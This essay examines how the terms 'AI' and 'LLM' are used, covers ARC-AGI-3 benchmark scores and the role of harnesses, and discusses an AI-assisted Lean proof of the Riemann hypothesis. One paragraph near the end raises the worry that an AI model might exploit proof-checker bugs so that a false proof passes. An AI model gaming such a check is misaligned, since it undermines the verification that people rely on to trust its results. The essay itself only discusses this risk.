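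People can also give other software credit for what chatbots do. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a language whose only word for any kind of transport is "vehicle". Its speakers argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side is talking about bikes and the other about trucks. When engineers make a breakthrough in rocketry, the media report that vehicles have become faster, and people call their car dealers to ask when they can buy one.

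Narayanan and Kapoor's real example of a car that people might mistake for a rocket is "predictive AI", which tries to forecast what will happen to individuals. One such program estimated that an 85-year-old American patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. When the time was up, she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying for her care anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI has made remarkable progress, while predictive AI often doesn't work at all. A better chatbot doesn't improve forecasts of how long a patient needs care, but an insurer who hears that "AI" has improved might think it does.

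A reader of Language Log pointed out a weakness in the comparison with vehicles. A truly intelligent system would be like all the vehicles at once, because it could do many kinds of work, as people can. LLMs are already a little like that, since one model now does work that used to take several systems. So some people say "AI" when they mean an LLM because they believe LLMs will take over most of what the other systems do. That prediction may turn out to be wrong, but these people aren't confusing the two terms.

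### Bender's case against the word

Bender would like to drop both that prediction and the term "artificial intelligence". She argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Calling them all AI suggests that a single machine folds proteins, plays chess, translates and chats, which would take a very flexible learner. These are separate systems, she says, built for separate purposes. She doesn't think a better definition would help. The term covers a great deal of software if it means anything that does what only people could do before, but no existing system qualifies if AI must do everything people can.

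Bender also explains why chatbots make the label so persuasive. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could answer "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender says people make sense of language by working out what its author must have meant, so they automatically imagine a mind behind any fluent text. She thinks LLMs rely on the same "parlor trick", and that the shared name "AI" lets salespeople use it to make unrelated products look intelligent.

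The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. It explains how an insurer might come to trust a poor forecasting program without anyone telling an outright lie. But Bender's claim that all these systems are "purpose-built" is out of date for LLMs, since companies now build them to do as many kinds of work as possible. The ELIZA example shows only that people can see a mind where there isn't one, not what LLMs can do, since they can write working programs and ELIZA couldn't.

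Bender's article is also a good test of whether critics do what they complain about. Its later sections, under headings such as "AI is an ideology" and "AI is a way to centralize power", bring together the harms of very different systems. These include face recognition, a program that screens families for the child welfare authorities in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an Albanian chatbot that the prime minister put in charge of public contracts, and an Amazon checkout system that was supposed to be automatic but depended on workers in India. She also discusses the electricity and water that data centres use. A reader could easily blame ChatGPT for all of this. Yet someone who objects to the electricity use has no particular reason to object to the screening program, and banning LLMs would not help the families it screens.

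Bender can reply that she is writing about the idea of AI and what people do with it. That works well for her point about accountability, because officials can hide behind any software. It works less well for her point about electricity, because electricity use depends on the machines themselves. Few people who repeat the argument will be as careful as she is here. She notes that her global figure covers data centres of every kind, and she blames the push for ever larger ones on "large models called AI".

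### Words that help because they are vague

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, think the field's whole vocabulary has this problem. Polysemy means that a word has several related meanings. It is strategic when speakers benefit from the ambiguity, by letting an audience hear the exciting meaning and falling back on a modest one if anyone objects. The paper calls this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting".

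One of their examples is "reasoning". Jason Wei and colleagues wrote a well-known paper about getting LLMs to produce intermediate text, which they called a chain of thought, before an answer. They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but the title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Journalists and investors will naturally take "reasoning" in its everyday sense. If a philosopher then complains, a researcher can answer that the word only means writing out intermediate steps.

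This is a fair description of the title, though the technical meaning has more substance than LaCroix and colleagues suggest. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it can't solve when it has to answer at once. "Reasoning" may still be the wrong word, but the researchers who used it were naming a real ability.

LaCroix and colleagues say that nobody has to intend to deceive. It is enough that people will predictably misunderstand the word and that universities, companies and the press reward its use. The software developer Glyph Lefkowitz, whom Willison quotes, takes a similar view of "AI". He thinks marketers choose the label because the public misunderstands it, but says much of the deception is unintentional. A company in an industry that everyone calls AI would find it very hard to sell its products under another name.

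LaCroix and colleagues mostly apply their theory to researchers, companies and the media, but it also fits words that critics use. The best example is "stochastic parrot", which Bender and her co-authors introduced in 2021. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on LessWrong, counts at least seven different claims that people make with the phrase. One is that an LLM merely records which tokens tend to follow which, as much simpler programs did around 2010. Others are that an LLM can't change its beliefs after training, and that it can't take responsibility for what it says, as a person who gives reasons must.

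The first claim is wrong about LLMs, and the third could be true even of a system that reasoned perfectly. A critic who loses the argument about the first can therefore move to the third and keep saying "stochastic parrot". One reader of the post replied that the 2021 paper never made the first claim. That may be true, but it doesn't matter much here, because a foreseeable misunderstanding is enough by LaCroix and colleagues' own standard. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, has since objected to one misunderstanding in a post called "No, 'AI' is not a stochastic parrot", that distinguishes LLMs from AI systems in general.

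"Glosslighting" arguably passes the test too. Most people think of gaslighting as deliberate cruelty that makes victims doubt their own sanity, so they will hear an accusation of deceit. LaCroix and colleagues explain in a footnote that philosophers and psychologists don't think gaslighting has to be intentional, which gives them a more modest meaning to fall back on. But they don't always keep to that meaning. They also write that the "end-goal" of both utopian and frightening stories about AI is "the generation of hype for the accumulation of capital", which suggests intent.

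### "AI is useless"

The meaning of "AI" can shift during an argument. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for references, finds that it made up half of them, and tells Ben that AI is useless. Ben answers that AI predicts protein structures, which is very useful to biologists.

Ben's example of AlphaFold refutes Ana's claim if "AI" means the whole field, since one useful system is enough, but it is irrelevant if "AI" means chatbots, because AlphaFold isn't one. Ana drew a conclusion about AI from evidence about a chatbot, and Ben took advantage of the difference.

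Ana and Ben can end this argument by naming the systems they mean. "This chatbot is useless for finding references" and "AlphaFold predicts protein structures" can both be true, so Ana and Ben have nothing to argue about unless one of them makes a further claim. Ana's statement is also now easy to check by asking the chatbot for 100 references and counting how many exist. If she instead claims that all LLMs are useless for everything, Ben can refute that without AlphaFold by showing her one LLM doing something useful, such as writing a working program.

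The same shift can help a salesperson, who might say that AI predicts protein structures, so the company's new AI assistant will be a great help to a customer's chemists. The AI that predicts protein structures is AlphaFold, and the assistant is an LLM. The assistant may help the chemists, but AlphaFold's success is no reason to believe it will. The salesperson would have to show that the assistant can do what AlphaFold does, or that it helps chemists in some other way.

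Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, has a sensible rule for naming systems, which is to be as specific as the point requires. Sometimes that means using a broader term than "LLM". Marcus's theory about unfamiliar examples is about neural networks in general, so presenting it as a complaint about LLMs alone would be misleading. Byrnes's warnings are about systems that don't exist yet, so "AI" is the right word for them.

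### Should people stop saying "AI"?

Leufer's rule comes from an article by Alexa Steinbrück in *Talking about 'AI'* (2026). Steinbrück, who took a degree in artificial intelligence in Amsterdam between 2010 and 2013, wants people, especially journalists, to use more specific names. She complains that promoters talk about AI as if it were one substance, citing Keir Starmer, who as British prime minister wanted to "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation. People who refuse to use AI often mean only the generative AI industry, with its billionaires and data centres.

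She suggests separating generative AI from older systems that classify or predict, and LLMs from the agents that companies build on them. She would also give a separate name to software that makes decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan, because it affects their rights. Small models that run on a phone or a pair of headphones, which she calls the bicycles of the AI world, would get their own name too. She also distinguishes a product from the model inside it. A chatbot's tendency to flatter its users comes from how a company designed the product and isn't a necessary feature of LLMs. Some of what companies sell as AI, such as a tool that synchronises calendars, may be ordinary software.

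These distinctions would improve many statistics. As Steinbrück says, a survey of how many German companies use AI has little value if one company means a chatbot and another means a program that predicts when a machine will break down. The distinctions would also help lawmakers, who may want different rules for a loan program and a hearing aid.

In *Naming Policy*, Chris Krycho announced that he would say "large language models" instead of "AI" because he thinks "intelligence" suggests unhelpful things about them. Willison chose "AI" in January 2024, after a year of writing "LLM" and having to explain it every time. Models that handled images were also making "LLM" less exact, and he decided that "AI" was good enough and that most people already understood it. He proposed telling readers that ChatGPT isn't AGI so that they wouldn't imagine a machine out of a film.

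Two days after that post, Willison (2024) apologised in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* for attacking a strawman and for implying that everyone else should do as he did. He accepted that there were many good arguments against the term. He still preferred to spend his time explaining what the technology could do rather than persuading people to rename it, but he called this a personal decision.

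Willison's choice is reasonable in everyday conversation, where nobody misunderstands a colleague who says that AI wrote the minutes. It causes trouble when someone claims that AI can or can't do something, because whether the claim is true depends on which AI they mean. His suggestion about AGI has also become less useful. In 2024 he thought nobody could dispute that ChatGPT wasn't AGI, but people now define AGI so differently that the term needs at least as much explaining as "LLM".

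Steinbrück is more careful about names than almost anyone, but her description of LLMs is incomplete. She calls them "highly sophisticated 'autocomplete' systems" that have learnt to predict the next word, which is a fair account of pretraining but leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Piper could therefore criticise her for describing older models, without objecting to any of the names she uses.

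## Whether an LLM with tools and memory is still an LLM

Critics who call LLMs "autocomplete", as Steinbrück does, can be accused of attacking a text-only LLM that no leading lab still builds. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a good case for examining that charge. François Chollet designed it to measure an ability he thought AI lacked, and the best score rose from 0.5% to 100% between March and November 2026. People now disagree about whether those scores are due to the models or to the software around them.

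### How Chollet's view of LLMs changed

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so he isn't impressed when a system does well at something it has practised extensively. He released his first test, ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and people take about 30 seconds to solve one.

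LLMs scored poorly on this for years, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set AGI back by years. He complained that OpenAI had led the big labs to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about LLMs had drawn people away from other ideas. The complaint about secrecy would apply to any profitable method.

Six months later, o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and said everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

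Whether this means Chollet had been wrong about LLMs depends on whether o3 is one. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists "base LLMs" separately from reasoning systems, and its review of the following year's contest called reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs" (ARC Prize, 2025). If they are, his doubts about LLMs were right. But o3 is still a network that outputs a probability for each possible next token, and most people would call it an LLM with extra training.

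Chollet in effect makes the narrow claim, and it has held up well. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the new test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that even the newest base LLMs did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The paper objects to reasoning models on a different ground, arguing that they reason well only in fields where they have a lot of knowledge and where their answers could be checked automatically during training, while people can reason about things they know little about.

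The Foundation also suspected that models had been trained on puzzles similar to ARC's. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the codes ARC puzzles use, although the prompt didn't mention them. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The model can then solve ARC puzzles with much less of the ability to adapt that they were supposed to measure.

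### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 therefore replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The games contain no words, letters or numbers, and nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. In one public game, LS20, the player carries a symbol and has to make it match a target, using objects on the board that rotate or recolour the symbol. The player also runs out of energy without reaching refuelling stations, each of which works only once. The player has to discover all of this by trying things.

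The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with the number a person took, h:

S = (h / a)²

If the person needed 20 actions and the AI needed 40, the AI gets 25%. If it needed 200, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2, and so on. Suppose an AI matches the person on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. Its score for the game is

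(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 54%

A little extra credit for beating the person can make up for a slow level, but not for an unfinished one.

The human standard is higher than the average tester's performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept the game if at least two finished it. For each level, h comes from a player slightly better than the median among those who completed it. Anyone who gave up or wandered about would score much less than 100%, and OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%.

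Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking is not penalized. This suits Chollet's interest in learning from little experience, but a system can still use an enormous amount of computation to choose each move, which Sunehag calls grind.

There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. ARC Prize uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and the fully private set for its contest. The hidden games are harder and deliberately differ from the public ones, so a score on the public games is much less informative than a score on the hidden ones. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' actions.

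### From 0.5% to 100%

The scores below are for the semi-private games. They come from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and its report on GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers the results announced on December 4. The standard harness is the same simple program for every company's model. A provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer supplies.

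| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it must be the adapter, given the model's 81.2% on the standard one.)

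According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The ARC Prize Foundation considers the benchmark beaten when an AI is as efficient as people at games it has never seen. Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game, while a person can usually finish a game in under 20 minutes.

Doing well on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee any of this. In October an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. That supports the Foundation's suspicion that some models had learned the puzzle format more than a general way of adapting.

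The companies could also have trained their models on thousands of home-made games with no instructions, and we can't tell from the scores whether they did. That practice would matter a great deal under Chollet's definition, which compares systems that have had the same experience, but much less to someone who wants an agent that can work out how to use unfamiliar software. Still, in April the Foundation gave reasoning models' "limited ability to cover novel domains" as a key reason they fell short of AGI, and that reason is much weaker now.

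The December results also included a contest for open-source systems that run without internet access. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry scored 91.25% on private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. The Foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and AGI a moving target by definition, so introducing a new test isn't a sign of bad faith. But someone who says after each test that the real gap lies elsewhere should eventually acknowledge how many gaps have closed.

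### What the two settings did

The gap between the two columns of the table comes from how much a model can remember between moves.

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness launched with a prompt stating that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. But a reasoning model does most of its thinking in private before it replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action.

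The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 pictures, and some moves produce several.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation, and compaction summarises old material instead of deleting it when space runs out. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer started from scratch at every move.

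The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison isn't valid, because Sol played the public games and Opus 5 played the semi-private ones.

The same article quotes Chollet's response, which was reasonable. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if every company's model ran with different settings, and thought clear reporting of the settings and cost would address it. ARC Prize now separately reports runs with what it calls the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, which "answer different evaluation questions", according to its testing policy. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning,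 in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

With the standard harness, more thinking raised Astra's score but didn't make up for losing its reasoning from earlier moves. It scored 38.6% at OpenAI's medium effort setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98% at both settings.

The standard harness thus creates a small version of the old-model problem, because it tests a model under conditions that its developer neither trains it for nor sells it in. ARC Prize had a good motive, since using one simple harness makes companies easier to compare and stops them from slipping in hints. But its stated principle was that an AGI shouldn't need "task-specific external handholding", and letting a player remember its own plan isn't handholding of that kind.

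### A model that writes the rules down

Other harnesses add much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe one that has an LLM write a program of the game while playing it. The program P predicts what the player will see next:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is what the screen shows at step t, aₜ is the action, and zₜ is the program's record of anything the screen doesn't show, such as which refuelling stations are empty. The hat on ô marks a prediction. The agent works in a loop:

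1. The LLM writes or revises the program, using what it has seen so far.
2. The harness replays every past move through the program and reports each wrong prediction.
3. The LLM chooses a target, which may be to win the level or just to test a guess, and runs a search inside the program for moves that reach it. This costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first move whose result doesn't match the prediction.

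In LS20, for example, the program predicted that an orange key would stay orange when it touched a certain object, but the key turned blue. The harness dropped the rest of the plan and sent the failed prediction back to the LLM, which could then add the missing rule.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI supply, which already let a model keep notes and run code. These are scores on the 25 public games:

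| Model | Company's coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

With the basic harness, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Fable 5 with Schema finished every game in fewer actions than the human standard. Its score of 99.2% isn't comparable to Astra's 99.9%, which came from the harder semi-private games.

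The team also removed parts of Schema one at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions. The complete system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model had to describe the rules in prose instead of code, and fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped the plan after a wrong prediction. In one LS20 level, the model without this check planned as if refuelling stations could be reused, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at an empty station.

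Schema is a good answer to LeCun's complaint that LLM agents can't predict the results of their actions. Schema's program is a world model by his definition, and the agent plans with it. This works because the games have exact rules that can be written as code. Nobody could write such a program for the feel of a wet plate, so Schema is a better answer for software and games than for kitchen work.

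It also bears on Sutton's complaint that LLMs don't learn after training. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, without changing its weights, for 36 hours in MazeBench, a large puzzle world with 256 rooms. Around action 2,600, the agent learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted the conversation at least 20 times, the agent used the same rule to plan a 38-move route across ice in a new room, and all its predictions were right. The program had about 2,000 lines by action 20,000, while a version that kept prose notes had more than 6,000 lines.

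This is lasting learning by any ordinary standard, but it is a favourable case because a rule about ice is easy to put into words or code. The insurance employee who senses that an invoice is wrong has learned something she can't write down, and a program of this sort wouldn't capture it.

### Does the credit belong to the model?

Constantin (2026) gives one answer in the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness explains the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, because nothing else important changed, but it doesn't explain the whole 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, and it scored 38.3% on easier games, so most of the gap between its score and Astra's must come from a better model.

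A harness can deserve all the credit for a score. The program that replays human moves gets 100% on the public games without any intelligence, because it contains the solutions. How much credit the LLM deserves depends on how much information about the task is built into the harness before the model starts. The provider adapter contains nothing about games and only returns the model's own reasoning. Schema is in between, because people supplied a general method of checking guesses against evidence, but the LLM had to find out about the ice and the refuelling stations itself.

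ARC Prize's early tests show why it distrusts harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses while seeing only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. The example supports this only in part, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had seen.

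People who build harnesses often credit the model. ARC Prize's report on an earlier round of the contest describes Tufa Labs' approach as keeping the harness light and letting the model decide what to do. The team credited its gains to better base models and image input, and said that hand-made tools hurt performance. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the contest's interim leaderboard with an open LLM running on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and recorded confirmed rules in files. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices rather than any one component.

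The border between model and harness also moves. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain of thought. It began as a trick that outside researchers used when prompting GPT-3, then became an internal project at OpenAI, and then became o1, a model that reasons without anyone asking it to. The Foundation expects the best harness ideas to keep going the same way. Something like this may already have happened to Schema's main idea. When Astra played with ARC Prize's harnesses, which gave it no tools, it wrote out the game's rules in logical form and made up its own shorthand to keep track of the board. (A company could still run tools behind its interface where a tester can't see them.)

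How credit is divided between the model and the harness matters less for the claims about AGI than the headlines suggest. The broad claim covers LLMs with anything added, including a harness, so a success for Schema or the adapter counts against it even if the harness deserves half the credit. That success can't count against the narrow claim. The division of credit does matter to a customer deciding whether to pay for a better model or hire someone to build a better harness.

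### Is this the hybrid that Marcus wanted?

Marcus counts an LLM that writes and runs code as neurosymbolic, and takes the success of such systems, including the Tower of Hanoi programs, as vindication. Schema fits his 2020 plan even better, because its program is the kind of constantly updated internal model he called for. The drop from 72.9% to 58.8% when the model had to use prose is direct evidence that explicit symbols help.

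Defenders of LLMs reply that the LLM writes the symbols and directs their use. In Schema, it identifies the objects on the screen, proposes possible rules, and chooses which guess to test next and what kind of search to run. The rest of the system is mostly a Python interpreter and a list of past moves. Marcus's 2020 plan also required a large store of knowledge about causes, but nobody had to build one for these games.

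In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a puzzle solver they built without a neural network. People wrote the methods it uses to recognise patterns, and it searches for short programs that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is respectable for a system that needs 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger report that the pair did better than either alone, as Marcus would predict. But Frieder's system, in which LLM agents write and test the programs, scored 87.22% on the same contest's interim leaderboard, so symbolic programs seem to be most useful when a good LLM writes them.

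Marcus was right that neural networks do better with explicit rules that a machine can run and check, and he said so when the idea was unfashionable. He has less support for the view that LLMs are the wrong basis for such a hybrid. If an LLM with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all been building neurosymbolic AI for some time, and Marcus can't cite their products both as vindication and as evidence that the field ignored him. He could fairly say that they adopted the approach late and without admitting it.

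### Did anyone say that text was enough?

Astra played the games with no words on the screen, which makes the word "language" in "large language model" look odd. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in 2024 that the name is a historical accident. He pointed out that an LLM models streams of tokens, and the method is the same whether the tokens stand for pieces of text, patches of an image, sounds or molecules. Anyone who argues that language is too narrow a basis for intelligence therefore also has to explain why the same problem affects a model trained on pictures and on the results of its own actions.

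Karpathy's point doesn't address every criticism of LLMs. A board with 4,096 cells is easy to turn into tokens, but a video of a busy street is hard, and LeCun thinks next-token prediction fails on that kind of data.

It is harder to find anyone in charge of a leading lab who claimed that text prediction alone would produce AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest in March 2023, when he disputed Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction couldn't surpass human performance. He argued that to predict text well enough, a network has to understand the reality behind it. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in Cambridge that November that pushing LLMs further wouldn't be enough for AGI, which would need another breakthrough. Hassabis has said something similar. The products never relied on text prediction alone either. ChatGPT had training on human feedback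 from launch, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a model that could take in images.

That doesn't make the narrow claim a strawman. *ARC-AGI-3* describes scaling up pretraining as the dominant approach to AGI research from 2019 to 2024, and companies spent billions of dollars on it. Critics who said in 2022 that it wouldn't be enough were disagreeing with an approach companies were actually pursuing, whatever the executives said about breakthroughs. The companies then added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, which suggests the critics had a point.

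The old-model charge is fair against critics who ignore what has been added to LLMs, including anyone who calls a 2026 system autocomplete and stops there, and LeCun when he argues from "just training on text". It is mostly unfair to Chollet, who changed his assessment within months of the first reasoning models and built a new test for them. It is also unfair against Marcus's theory, because the theory covers all neural networks and the puzzles he relies on were given to reasoning models, though his best-known examples are now old. It hardly applies to Sutton, because every model in the table above still has fixed weights when it plays. Whatever Astra worked out about one game was lost when the next run began, unless someone had saved its notes.

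## Whether success in mathematics carries over to other work

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have exact rules, and the player sees the result of every move. Mathematics is similar, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. LLMs have had their most famous success in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is correct, but people disagree about what it means for other difficult work, most of which has no such check.

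### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s can be a complex number. (Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to values of s for which this sum has no limit.) The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann thought that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which puts them on a single line. This matters because the zeros control how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

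*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Alpöge and Claude constructed certain weighted sums over the primes up to x. They showed that these sums stay below about x^(½+9ε) over long ranges of x, where ε can be as small as you like.
2. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push such a sum over that limit. If the real part were 0.6, the sum would grow roughly like x^0.6, which at x = 10²⁰ is 100 times as large as √x. So there are no such zeros.
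3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. A zero to the left of the line would need a partner to the right, and there are none on the right, so all of them are on the line.

Mathematicians understood the last two steps well already. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The step that amazed him most was Claude's suggestion to chain together about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. When x is a trillion, that is a million lifts in a row.

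Alpöge says he knows little about this area of mathematics, and he announced the proof before he fully understood it. His timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI published a result that gave him one of his starting points, and ends on 16 November.

### How Lean checked it

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already proved. For instance, the kernel rejects a proof that divides both sides of an equation by x without showing that x isn't zero.

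Such a proof has to build on existing work. People who use Lean share a library called Mathlib, which has nearly two million lines of formalised mathematics, according to Lean's website. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians had already added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to the library. Alpöge and Claude therefore had to prove a statement that other people had written and vetted.

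The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that its theorem was the same as Mathlib's, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. Several other checkers then rechecked the proof, and one of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein also ran nanoda himself, and it checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems without finding an error, according to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

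Proof checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that this became a more pressing worry in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner hadn't seen any AI try this without being asked, but he had just created con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it also accepted the Riemann proof.

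### Marcus's reading

Two days after the announcement, Marcus argued that people were misreading the result. He objected first to the idea that AI had solved the problem alone. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who also knows a lot about AI, and Marcus thinks current AI couldn't have solved the problem without him.

An earlier attempt supports him. By August, Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, though it found a new result on a related problem. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. Three months later, with Alpöge's guidance, Claude succeeded. The two attempts aren't directly comparable, because the model may have improved and OpenAI's October result wasn't available for the first one.

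But the August result also counts against Marcus, because nobody had asked for it. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician studied it afterwards.

A better-known case is the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but the four corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, eventually staying below n raised to any fixed power greater than 1. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*,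 describes this as the first time an LLM had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

Some successes didn't involve a professional mathematician. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop. So Marcus is right that the Riemann proof depended on expert guidance, but plenty of new mathematics no longer does.

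Marcus also complained that the proof, at 250,000 pages, was hardly elegant and had produced no new techniques. The page count was wrong. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called the figure a joke. The real document had about 60,000 pages, and he expected most of them to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

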